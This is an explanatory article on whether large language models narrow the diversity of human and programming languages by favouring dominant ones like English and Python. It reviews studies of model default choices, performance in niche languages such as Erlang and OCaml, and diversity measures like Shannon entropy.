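# How large language models may homogenise languages and programming ecosystems by favouring dominant ones

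## What homogenisation means and how it could happen

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text and code by continuing whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and assistants that help programmers write software run on LLMs. Developers build an LLM from training data, a very large collection of writing and code, much of it from the public internet. This data contains far more English than Yoruba, and far more code in Python than in Erlang, a programming language with few users. Some linguists and computer scientists worry that this imbalance will affect which languages people use. If LLMs work best in the languages that already dominate, people may use those languages more and the others less. This would be a form of homogenisation, a fall in diversity that can mean fewer languages, tools or styles in real use, or a larger share for the leading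 ones.

Human languages can drop out of use, as when families who spoke Quechua bring up their children in Spanish. A language can also survive but become less varied, as when people still write English but in fewer dialects and personal styles. Programmers can settle on fewer programming languages and on fewer libraries and frameworks, the ready-made code they build programs from. These changes don't always happen together. If English gained a hundred million speakers in Lagos and Manila, other languages would come under pressure, but English would probably become more varied. A human language that no child learns is very difficult to bring back, whereas a programmer can revive a forgotten programming language from its manual.

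### The feedback loop

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Providers also charge by the token, so languages that need more tokens for the same text cost more to use. In training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text, then tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

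In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review work in linguistics, psychology and computer science. They attribute homogenisation to the next-token prediction objective as well as to the training data. Next-token prediction favours likely continuations, so common phrasings crowd out rare ones, and tuning on people's ratings tends to reduce variety further. A model's output can therefore be less varied than its training data. If half the programs for a task are in Python, a model that always gave the likeliest answer would use Python every time.

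The worry about homogenisation joins five steps into a circle:

1. The training data are skewed: they hold much more material in dominant languages than in others.
2. Quality is uneven, because the LLM makes fewer mistakes where it had more data.
3. The LLM makes a default choice. When the person has not specified a language, tool or style, it uses a dominant one.
4. People adopt what the LLM produces, and carry the habit into their own work.
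5. What they publish becomes new training data, more skewed than the old.

Suppose a shopkeeper in Ibadan, Nigeria, wants a chatbot's help with a letter to a supplier. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but little text online, so the chatbot writes clumsy Yoruba but good English. The shopkeeper sends the English draft, starts in English the next time, and eventually puts the shop's web page in English too. The next model's training data then contain slightly less Yoruba than they otherwise would.

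Suppose a small company asks a coding agent, an LLM that plans, writes, runs and corrects code by itself, for a service that passes messages between phones. Erlang would suit the job, since engineers at Ericsson designed it for telephone exchanges. But nobody at the company specifies a language, and the agent writes Python. The code works, the company hires Python programmers to maintain it, and the program ends up in a public repository that is used to train the next model.

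Any of these links can fail. The shopkeeper may find the chatbot's Yoruba so poor that he keeps writing his Yoruba letters by hand, so he writes as much Yoruba as before. The company's engineers may ask for Erlang from the start. The next model's developers may commission Yoruba text, or filter out code that other models wrote. Some links could even have the opposite effect, since a programmer who never learned Erlang can now ask an LLM to write it. So a bias at one step does not show that the next step follows. Tests of the models can establish the second and third steps, but establishing the fourth requires evidence about what people write, say or install. Even if the loop does close, the skew may fade if each round passes on less of it than it received.

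Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop that is already under way, in which users absorb the models' habits and carry them into public language. Their review gathers findings on separate steps of the loop but does not measure the whole loop in one population.

### Measuring diversity

A plain count of languages says little about how evenly people use them. A country where 99% of people speak one language and the remaining 1% speak fifty others has 51 languages, but few would call it very diverse. Researchers therefore often use Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory:

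H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of each option, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means summing over all options. H is zero when one option has the entire share, and it rises as the shares become more equal. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number, which is the number of equally used options that would give the same diversity as the observed shares.

If three languages have 50, 30 and 20% of use, their entropy terms (−p ln p) are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322. These add up to 1.03, so the effective number of languages is exp(1.03), or about 2.8. With shares of 80, 15 and 5%, the effective number drops to about 1.8, although all three languages are still in use. A model that always produced the most common language would reduce it to 1.

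| Shares of use | H | Effective number, exp(H) | Squared-share version, 1/Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3% | 1.10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50, 30, 20% | 1.03 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 80, 15, 5% | 0.61 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The last column divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives rare options less weight. *WikiLingDiv* (Essfors and Baumann, 2026) uses this version to study which language editions of Wikipedia people read, because automatic scraping can inflate the traffic of rarely visited editions. In Russia, the Russian edition draws 88% of page views, so the effective number cannot exceed 1.3. In Estonia, where English has 43%, Estonian 35% and Russian 16%, it is about 3.

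English can hold a very large share of reading without that share growing. It accounted for almost half of all Wikipedia page views worldwide from 2015 to 2024, yet within countries reading became slightly more diverse. Essfors and Baumann compared 2015 with 2023 in 199 countries and territories and found that the effective number of languages rose in 137 and fell in 62, with an average gain of about 7%. They could not exclude bots from the counts. They also held each country's list of languages fixed at those present in 2015, so the gain reflects readers moving away from the leading edition, not new languages arriving. Nearly all of that period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

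### What favoured dominant human languages before LLMs

Ethnologue, a reference database of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that this count includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more, if a community still identifies with them. An earlier edition of Ethnologue classed 3,078 of 7,168 languages, or 43%, as endangered. According to Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?*, just 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, while endangered languages often have fewer than 1,000 users.

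Islands Business' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (2026) estimates that over 88 million people, roughly 1% of the world's population, speak a language at risk of vanishing this century. If they all moved to larger languages, in proportion to those languages' present size, more than 40% of the world's languages could disappear, while the effective number, calculated from squared shares of speakers, would fall by only about 2%. The plain count of languages therefore matters more for survival, and the effective number is better suited to measuring concentration among the languages people use.

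The number of languages began to fall before European colonialism, which made the decline worse. Damián Blasi and colleagues modelled the number of languages over the past 12,000 years, using the size of 171 hunter-gatherer and fisher societies and estimates of the early human population. The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) reports their estimate of some 4,500 to 6,200 languages before farming, a peak in the tens of thousands between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, and then a steep fall that coincided with the growth of large states and empires. The model is coarse and does not identify which empires caused the fall. In Scientific American's *Humanity’s ‘golden age’ of language may have occurred 2,000 years ago*, the linguist Lyle Campbell calls the work "highly speculative", and another linguist, Johanna Nichols, doubts that neighbouring communities in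 such a world spoke distinct languages. Their speech may have changed gradually from one village to the next.

Claire Bowern, one of the leaders of the study, says in KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* that a language disappears when its speakers are killed or when they shift to another language, willingly or under force. Only shift is relevant to LLMs. The usual pressures to shift are migration, and jobs, schools and media that use a national or global language. Indonesia, where the state made Indonesian the sole language of education and government, has 425 endangered languages, the most of any country. Islands Business directly blames this policy, but a country with more than 700 language communities would have many endangered languages under almost any policy.

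Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, tried to separate the causes of language endangerment statistically. They tested 51 possible predictors across 6,511 languages, accounting for the tendency of related and neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered. The strongest predictor was a small number of first-language speakers. Denser roads and more years of schooling also went with greater endangerment, while national income and life expectancy did not. Languages bordering many other local languages were, on average, less endangered. People in such places often speak several languages without giving up their own.

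These are correlations, and the best model explained 34% of the variation. It could not account for massacres or the removal of children from their parents, and its schooling data were only national averages. Still, the pattern is relevant to chatbots. Contact with another language does not by itself endanger one's own, but a school that teaches only in the national language also gives families a practical reason to prefer that language. A chatbot useful mainly in English would be more like such a school than like a neighbouring village where people speak another language.

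Bromham and colleagues also projected that, without intervention, the rate of language loss could triple within 40 years, with more than 1,500 languages lost by the end of the century. They published the projection in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. Faster loss in the coming decades would therefore not, on its own, be evidence that LLMs were contributing.

### Why programmers already crowded together

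The Matthew effect, in which what is already popular gains most, also occurs among programming languages. In *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) examined 213,471 projects from 2000 to 2010 on SourceForge, then the leading site for open-source software. Six languages accounted for 75% of the projects and twenty for 95%. Java had about 20%, C++ 17%, C 14%, PHP 12%, and Python and C# about 6% each. On the squared-share measure, this is equivalent to eight or nine equally popular languages, out of the 100 that the site tracked.

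They also asked 1,679 programmers what had influenced the choice of language for their latest project. Over 60% said open-source libraries had a medium or strong influence, more than for any other factor. Four of the top five factors concerned existing code or people's familiarity with the language. Simplicity came last, at about 25%. A programmer who picks Java for its libraries may well write another Java library, so popularity reinforces itself even without LLMs.

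Developers also tended to move to popular languages when they changed projects. Starting from a language picked at random, a developer stayed with it for the next project 18% of the time and went to one of the six most popular languages 52% of the time. Popularity and prior use together predicted more than three quarters of choices. But small languages persisted, and those that appeared only once in the survey made up 6% of its projects. A less popular language could also lead in a speciality, as C did over C++ for compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. The evidence is old and has biases, since most respondents came from technology news sites in the summer of 2012 and described their own motives.

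Programmers also change languages easily. In the same survey, 21% had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it, and older developers knew roughly as many languages as younger ones. An LLM could therefore alter the mix of programming languages within a few years, and a better LLM or a change of fashion could reverse the effect.

### How much of the web is in English

The web supplies much of the training data, so its mix of languages matters at both ends of the loop. The most quoted figures come from W3Techs, a company that surveys websites. Its *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English on 55.6% of sites in January 2015, 63.6% in January 2022 and 49.4% in January 2026. Its *Percentages of websites using various content languages broken down by web servers* (2026) shows 49.5% in September 2026.

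The recorded fall in English's share of websites since chatbots arrived may not reflect a real change in the web. In the same series, German falls from 6.0% of sites in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022, then climbs back to 5.9% by 2026. German websites surely did not vanish and return on that scale. A change in the sample or the method is the likelier explanation, and it would affect the English figures too.

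A rival count, *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), puts English at 22% of web pages. It comes from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, which ran its language-detection program, MECILDI, on the million most visited sites. The gap comes largely from what each side counts. OBDILCI's *English@Web-W3Techs Bias* explains that W3Techs overlooks that many sites exist in several languages, so a hotel site with English, German and French pages adds only to the English total. OBDILCI corrects for this by dividing the W3Techs figure by the average number of languages per site. The correction is rough, since OBDILCI's own example, 56% divided by 3, gives 19% rather than 22%. OBDILCI estimates 20 to 27% for the whole web, and warns that lists of the most visited sites favour European languages and miss much of what people read in China.

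The page count is probably closer to what a developer gathering training data would find, since an LLM learns from pages, not sites. But neither count records who or what wrote the text. Machine translation can add thousands of pages in a language without adding any writers, so English's share can fall even while fewer people write in other languages.

Any effect would also take longer to appear in human languages than in programming. A language becomes endangered when children stop learning it, and a child born in the month of ChatGPT's release turned four in November 2026. Counts of living languages therefore cannot yet show any effect of chatbots, whereas a programmer can take up a new programming language during one project.

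## Which programming language LLMs choose when none is specified

The loop's third step, the default choice, is easiest to test in programming, because a researcher can ask an LLM for a program without naming a language and count which languages it uses. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLMs this way in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. The models were released between November 2022 and November 2024. They included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3.2.

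### Exercises and new projects

Twist and colleagues took up to 200 coding problems from each of six public collections, excluding any that mentioned one of the fifty most popular programming languages, and requested three solutions to each. Python made up 90 to 97% of the solutions, depending on the model. When one language has a 90% share, the effective number of languages, calculated from squared shares, is at most about 1.2, compared with eight or nine for SourceForge projects in the 2000s. The comparison is loose, because SourceForge held whole programs, while many of these problems need only a few lines and many human programmers would also solve them in Python.

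The models chose Python less often on AixBench, a collection of task descriptions from comments in public Java code. They answered between 39 and 78% of its problems in Python, and both Claude models used Java more often than Python. The descriptions don't name Java, so the models presumably responded to something else in the wording, such as Java programmers' vocabulary. Contest problems lack such clues, and every model answered at least 94% of them in Python, even though they have published solutions in C++, Java and Python.

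Twist and colleagues then described five new projects for which Python is a poor fit: a high-traffic web server, a graphical application for several operating systems, a low-latency trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a command-line tool for system-level programming. Python programs usually run more slowly than programs in compiled languages such as C++ or Rust, and standard Python has traditionally let only one thread execute Python code at a time. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and JavaScript in eight. None of the 4,000 responses used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

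The 58% is the share of combinations in which Python came first, not Python's share of the code. It is also not an estimate of how often LLMs choose Python for projects in general, because Twist and colleagues picked these five projects to be poorly suited to Python. Some of the models' choices are arguably defensible. The prompts asked for initial code, and a Python prototype is a reasonable first draft of many programs. JavaScript, which five of the eight models favoured for the web server, is a common choice for that job. Python is harder to defend for the trading platform, because the prompt required low latency, but seven of the eight models still wrote mostly Python. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used Java in 63% of its responses and C++ in 30%.

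### The gap between recommended and used language

The same models gave quite different answers when Twist and colleagues asked them to rank the best languages for each project. Rust came first in six of the 40 lists and Python in none. In 33 of the 40 cases (83%), the language a model ranked first was not the one it used most often when writing code.

GPT-4o mini shows how large the gap could be. The last column gives its output when the prompt told it to rank the languages first and use the ranking:

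| Project | Top of its list | Language written by default | Language written after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Go | JavaScript 73%, Python 28%, Go 2% | Go 98%, Rust 2% |
| Graphical application | JavaScript | JavaScript 72%, Dart 38%, Python 14% | JavaScript 96%, Dart 3% |
| Trading platform | C++ | Python 100% | C++ 100% |
| Parallel task library | C++ | Python 99%, C++ 1% | Rust 61%, C++ 37% |
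| System-level tool | C | Python 81%, C 23% | C 100% |

(Some responses used more than one language, so a cell can add up to more than 100%.)

Next-token prediction could plausibly explain why the languages a model recommends can differ from those it uses. On the web, questions about the best language for a trading platform tend to be followed by comparisons of C++, Java and Rust, while requests for code tend to be followed directly by code, often in Python. A model can learn both patterns without using the first to guide the second. Twist and colleagues say only that a model's recommendations are a weak signal of what it will write.

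The study also tested two other additions to the prompt, one asking the model to think step by step about the language and one asking it to double-check its choice. Across the three additions, tested on GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, the top-ranked language was the most used in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 10 without an addition. Adding one sentence to the prompt was therefore often enough to get the models to make a better choice.

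Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, did much less. GPT-4o mini wrote Python for the trading platform every time at its default temperature of 1.0, and Qwen2.5-Coder did so at every setting up to 1.5. Extra randomness leads to other languages only if the model already gives them a meaningful probability.

### The same habit with libraries

Twist and colleagues also gave the models 525 Python tasks without saying which libraries to use. Every model relied most on the same three: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. The reference solution didn't use NumPy in 35 to 45% of the tasks where a model imported it. In some of these cases, the model used NumPy only for simple arithmetic. A reference solution is only one correct answer, so an extra import isn't necessarily a mistake, but it adds a dependency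 that the program may not need.

The prompt had told the models to use at least one external library, which could have inflated the figures, but removing that instruction changed little. Imports clearly fell only when the models were told to stay within Python's standard library unless strictly necessary, and the remaining imports came from the same familiar set.

Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries over the 525 tasks, while the reference solutions use 34. The models' counts are therefore poor evidence that LLMs narrow the range of libraries used. Twist and colleagues nonetheless see a lack of diversity, because more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads by July 2025.

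The models used pandas, released in 2010, for 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a 2020 alternative whose GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) were growing twice as fast. For a web server, 88% of responses used the framework Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI, which was also growing faster.

Some of this preference for older libraries is a delay in adopting newer ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most recent training data of the eight models, up to July 2024, and used FastAPI in 48% and 23% of their web servers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with data up to September 2021, never used it. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B had data up to May 2024 and still used Flask every time. To the extent that models' defaults lag a few years behind current practice, they slow a new library's adoption without preventing it.

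### Why Python

Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python in the training data fully explains why models choose it so often. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should give a more balanced mix than 90% or more Python. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they choose the training data or when they tune the model afterwards. Outsiders can't check this, since developers usually keep the exact mix of code secret.

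The default could also arise without any such favouritism. A model's choice for a short, general exercise is better compared with the languages people use to answer similar questions online than with GitHub as a whole. Python is probably more common in those answers than in software overall. Tuning on people's ratings, which tends to reduce variety, can then make a model choose Python almost every time.

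The way models are tested may also contribute to the Python default. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, note that researchers use Python more than any other language to measure how well models program. This gives developers who want good scores a reason to train their models on Python problems. However, none of the experiments so far has varied the amount of Python in training or testing to see whether the default changes.

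Python may also often be the sensible choice. It is concise, many people can read it, and its popular libraries are well maintained. It also runs without a separate compiling step, whereas Wu and colleagues found that coding agents repeatedly produced programs that would not compile in languages less familiar to them. For a beginner who wants to rename a folder of photographs, a Python script that works straight away is better than a faster Rust program that doesn't. Convenience is a good explanation for the choice of Python in the exercises but a poor one for the trading platform, for which the same models ranked C++ or Rust first.

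### What newer models do

All eight models are now old. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on a much harder task. Each ran as a coding agent and received a finished program and its documentation, without source code or internet access. It had to write a new program that behaved identically, in a language of its choice. The 200 originals ranged from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

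Python was again the most common choice, but it accounted for only 36% of the 1,800 runs. Rust had 25%, Go 20%, C and C++ together 13%, and shell scripts 6%. Half of the runs used the same language as the original program. The agents kept the original language for 70% of the Go programs, 46% of the C or C++ programs and 44% of the Rust programs.

These shares give an effective number of languages, exp(H), of about 4.4, counting C and C++ as one. The originals were nearly all in Rust, Go, C or C++, so their effective number, counted the same way, is at most about 3.2. By this measure the agents' code was more varied than the human code it imitated, largely because of how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark. They looked for compiled programs, so the originals included no Python, and any Python the agents wrote added variety. In a collection that was already mostly Python, the agents' use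 of Python would have reduced variety.

Rust's rise from zero to 25% may reflect changes in the models, the tasks or both. Newer models commonly work through a problem before answering, and prompting even GPT-4o mini to do so made it choose Python less often. The tasks also changed, and an agent that has to copy a well-known Rust program may recognise it from its training data or find clues in its documentation and error messages. Neither study separates these explanations, but running the earlier experiment's five project descriptions on current models would.

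When the agents departed from the original language, they still usually chose Python. Half of the runs used a different language, and 72% of those used Python, or 36% of all runs. When Yang and colleagues prohibited the original language, Python's share of all runs rose to 51%.

Under the prohibition, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored noticeably lower, while all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, which suggests that the GPT models' unrestricted choices had not been the best for them. Yang and colleagues conclude that models may not reliably judge which language suits a task and their own abilities. The tests checked only what a program did, not its speed, so a slow Python copy of a fast tool lost no marks. Even so, the agents chose Rust, Go, C or C++ in 58% of the unrestricted runs.

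### Who leaves the language out

A programmer can override the default by adding "in Rust" to the request. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that professionals seldom leave the language out. The people who do are mostly beginners, who struggle to write detailed prompts, and "vibe coders", who describe what they want and leave most technical decisions to the LLM. Twist and colleagues do not estimate how many requests name no language. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) separately examines such requests in real English-language conversations with ChatGPT.

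People adding to an existing program don't need to name a language, because the code already shows it. An LLM's default language therefore matters mainly for new projects, especially those whose owners don't mind which language they get. Many of these owners would never have written Erlang or Rust. If a shop owner has an LLM write a first stock-keeping program in Python, no other language loses a programmer, but the total amount of Python grows, so smaller languages can lose share even if they keep all their users.

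Coding agents can work in more languages than their default choices suggest. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes agents that built working chess engines in every category of language tried, from Python and Rust to the business language COBOL and Brainfuck, a deliberately impractical language with only eight commands. For Brainfuck, though, the agent wrote 5,000 to 10,000 lines of Python that generated the program.

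Armin Ronacher, the creator of Flask, argues in the blog post *Fast and Hard Code* that LLMs make the choice of language matter much less, because a programmer can have an LLM write in a language they don't know or later rewrite a program in another. Ronacher, who has long used Rust, sees people publishing Rust code who might not have chosen it before, and thinks they now choose languages much more on marketing. This is one programmer's impression, but if it is right, some people are overriding the models' default and choosing Rust, which the eight older models never chose for the five projects.

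## How well LLMs write less common programming languages

A programmer can override an LLM's default language by asking for another, but that helps only if the LLM writes the other language well. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking five LLMs to solve 3,011 problems in nine languages, including Erlang and Racket, a relative of Lisp used mainly in teaching and research. The problems came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that automatically checks each program against hidden tests. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Turbo. Each had one attempt per problem and could not run its code first.

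| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3, all problems | DeepSeek-V3, hard problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash, all problems | Qwen3-Turbo, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 37.0% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 52.9% | 64.5% | 38.6% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 58.5% | 68.6% | 32.5% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 58.3% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
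| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 33.1% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 41.9% | 58.6% | 21.7% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 47.2% | 51.8% | 2.2% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 4.6% | 17.1% | 3.3% |

DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five models, solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang. The gap was much wider on the 720 hard problems. It solved 426 of them in Python, about thirteen times as many as in Erlang or Racket, where it solved 33 each.

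Gu and colleagues report that the best scores on hard problems were 50 to 63% in popular languages and 0 to 6% in unpopular ones. The gap therefore cannot exceed 63 percentage points, although they also write that it grows to between 58 and 95 points on these problems. DeepSeek-V3's gap between Python and Erlang was 40 points on easy problems, 64 on medium ones and 55 on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap shrank from 77 points on easy problems to 46 on hard ones, because it solved almost nothing in Erlang at any level.

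Most of the Erlang and Racket programs failed before they ran. LeetCode's compiler rejected 94% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Erlang programs and 73% of its Racket programs. The model had no compile errors in Python or JavaScript, but only because LeetCode runs them without a separate compiling step. A missing bracket that would stop a C++ program from compiling counts as a runtime error in Python, and the model had 726 runtime errors in Python and 13 in C++. This makes error types hard to compare across languages but does not affect the overall scores.

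For DeepSeek-V3, the columns for wrong answers and compile errors seem to be swapped, since they show 162 compile errors and no wrong answers in Python. After swapping them back, compile errors account for 63% of its Erlang failures and 76% of its Racket failures.

### Which languages count as unpopular

When comparing popular with unpopular languages, Gu and colleagues grouped Go and Rust with Erlang and Racket. This is odd because, by their own count, Go has more starred projects than C, and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Go than in C or JavaScript.

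The size of the gap that Gu and colleagues report is also doubtful. For DeepSeek-V3, they give a mean difference of 44.8 points between the two groups, but averaging its scores by language gives 76.3% for the popular group and 48.3% for the other, a difference of 28 points. The same calculation for the other four models gives differences of 22 to 36 points, compared with the 29 to 42 they report. They do not explain the discrepancy.

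The scores by language are more informative than either average. DeepSeek-V3's scores for the seven languages with at least 38,000 starred projects are all within 12 points of one another, but its score drops by 47 points between Rust and Erlang. This looks more like a threshold than a steady slope, because more public code seems to add little once a language has enough. The threshold also depends on the model, since Qwen3-Turbo failed almost completely in Rust. The test included no language with between 1,200 and 38,000 projects, so it cannot show where DeepSeek-V3's threshold lies.

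### What the judge may have added

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Turbo solved none of the 3,011 problems in Erlang. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 333 in Racket, which has fewer projects than Erlang. A model that knows Erlang poorly should still solve some of the easy problems, so a score of zero suggests a systematic cause.

LeetCode's format may help explain why models do poorly in Erlang. The site expects a function with a particular name and supplies the surrounding code, whereas a normal Erlang file opens with lines that name the module and list its functions. The prompt-building code in the paper's appendix appears to include a problem's title and description but not the starter code that shows the expected function. Models have probably been trained on thousands of LeetCode answers in Python and can reproduce the format from memory, but answers in Erlang are rare.

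After each reply, a program extracted the code, deleted comments and debugging lines, and submitted the rest. The rules for Erlang and Racket delete only lines that begin with the language's comment sign, which should do no harm. Gu and colleagues do not report manually checking how many rejected programs were correct code in the wrong wrapper. Resubmitting a hundred of them with the wrapper corrected would answer the question. LeetCode accepted 732 Erlang programs from DeepSeek-V3, so the procedure could work.

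The choice of problems may also have favoured Python. Gu and colleagues say they chose new problems from 2025, but LeetCode publishes far fewer than 3,011 problems in a year, so most must be older. Python solutions to old problems are widely available online, and a model may partly remember them. Gu and colleagues reasonably treat this overlap as a sign of a language's popularity, but it makes the test overstate the gap between languages that a programmer would meet on a new task.

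Some of the gap between common and less common languages is still real. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used contest problems in which a program reads and prints plain text, so that no website's format could affect the results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, writing without tools, solved only 6% of them in OCaml, a functional language with few users, and 6% in Fortran.

### Seventeen applications on six stacks

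Gu and colleagues then tested frameworks by having three coding tools build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library catalogue and a meeting-room booking system, on six sets of frameworks. The tools were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5. The experimenter gave each tool the specification and the frameworks to use, then only pasted error messages back into the chat until the application worked or the attempts ran out.

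Vue with Spring Boot, React with Express, and Django produced working versions of most applications, often within one to three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix did much worse, with many applications taking more than five attempts or never working. FastAPI is a Python framework with more GitHub stars than Django or Spring Boot in the study's list, but it is much younger than either. Its poor result fits the delay that Twist and colleagues saw with libraries, where models relied on older code after programmers had begun to move on from it.

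In another experiment, the tools built eight more specialised systems, each with three alternative sets of frameworks. Gu and colleagues report that mainstream sets needed one or two rounds of correction and niche sets five to ten. They label the mainstream sets "A", but option A in the prompts is Rust for one system and Elixir, a small language related to Erlang, for another. They also write that the models favoured Python and JavaScript where Go or Rust would suit better. But the prompts specified the frameworks, so the experiment could not have revealed a preference.

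The two parts of the study are good evidence for the loop's second step, uneven quality. Gu and colleagues describe an "AI productivity tax" on niche languages and warn that it may speed up their decline. But they did not track whether poor results led programmers to switch languages, and they say that separating the effect of AI from older causes of popularity is still an open question.

### The same problems in twelve languages

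The gap comes partly from how developers train their models. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) gave 24 openly available models the same contest problems in 12 languages, using only problems from February to May 2025 to limit the chance that the models had seen them. The average score across all the models was highest in Python (48%), followed by Java and C++ (about 44%), and lowest in Scala (under 29%).

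The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored between 70 and 72% in nine of the twelve languages, including Rust, Ruby and Kotlin. It did worse in Scala (54%) and C# (57%). C# is one of the most widely used languages, so a shortage of code cannot explain that score. Alibaba's large Qwen3 reasoning model did better than GPT-OSS in C# but far worse in Rust, where it scored 48%.

Some models were trained to reason about code mainly in Python, and their scores fell sharply in other languages. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64% of the problems in Python, 41% in Java and 3% in Rust. The web contains plenty of Rust code, and several models of similar size handled Rust far better, so this gap must come largely from the focus on Python in training after pretraining. Including more languages at that stage could presumably narrow it.

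The twelve languages are all fairly common, however, and Ivanova and colleagues did not test commercial models. As in Gu and colleagues' test, the models also had only one attempt at each task, but most programmers no longer use the best models that way.

### Agents that can run a compiler

A coding agent can compile its program, read the error and try again, which should remove many of the failures that Gu and colleagues counted. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha measured the extent of this effect. They gave agents 100 contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, using five models from 2026. Each agent could see and run all the tests, and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem.

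| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml | OCaml's output tokens relative to Python's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 1.28 times |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99% | 1.54 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 77% | 1.69 times |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 62% | 1.44 times |

For the three stronger models, the difference in success between languages nearly vanished. The difference in token use remained, because the agents needed more corrections. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct Python program at the first attempt on 90 of the 100 problems, while in OCaml 27 sessions got stuck straight after the first draft, though most recovered. Program length did not explain the extra tokens. For the three models with openly available weights, the median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java, but the agents used a median of 6,706 tokens to produce it,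 compared with 2,548 in Python.

When Gemma was stuck in OCaml, 92% of its failed versions did not compile, so it rarely found out whether its method was right. On one problem it got stuck 14 times and spent about the last seven turns alternating between two earlier attempts before it identified the error. The same method then passed every test.

The ratios in the table come from a statistical model that compares languages on the same problem, and they describe a typical case. Totals can differ because a few hard problems use most of the tokens. Including failed sessions, GPT-5.5 used about 9% more output tokens per solved problem in OCaml than in Python, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 7% fewer. GPT-5.5's typical token use was as high in Java as in OCaml, although a large public collection of code holds around 200 gigabytes of Java and only a small amount of OCaml. For the strongest models,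 typical token use was higher in any language other than Python, and the increase had little to do with how rare the language was.

### Chess engines in seventeen languages

For *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Mathieu Acher and Jean-Marc Jézéquel had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build complete chess programs in 17 languages. These programs are longer than solutions to contest problems because they have to generate legal moves, search ahead and evaluate positions. The agents built a working engine in every language without any advice on chess or program design. Some of the languages, including the array language APL and the proof language Lean, apparently had no comparable open-source chess program before.

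Acher and Jézéquel then had the engines play opponents of known strength and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. Only engines in Java and Rust reached 1,900 or more. COBOL engines rated around 1,300 to 1,400, Lean about 1,270 and APL about 690. Engines in mainstream languages cost a median of about $40 in tokens at a standard price, while those in COBOL and Brainfuck cost between about $60 and $470 and needed 24 to 51 prompts.

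An engine can be weak even if the agent wrote the language well, because a slower language lets it examine fewer moves in the same time. To isolate part of this effect, Acher and Jézéquel had Codex translate one Java engine, rated about 2,100, into Rust and COBOL with the same design. The Rust version scored about 1,920 and the COBOL version about 1,400.

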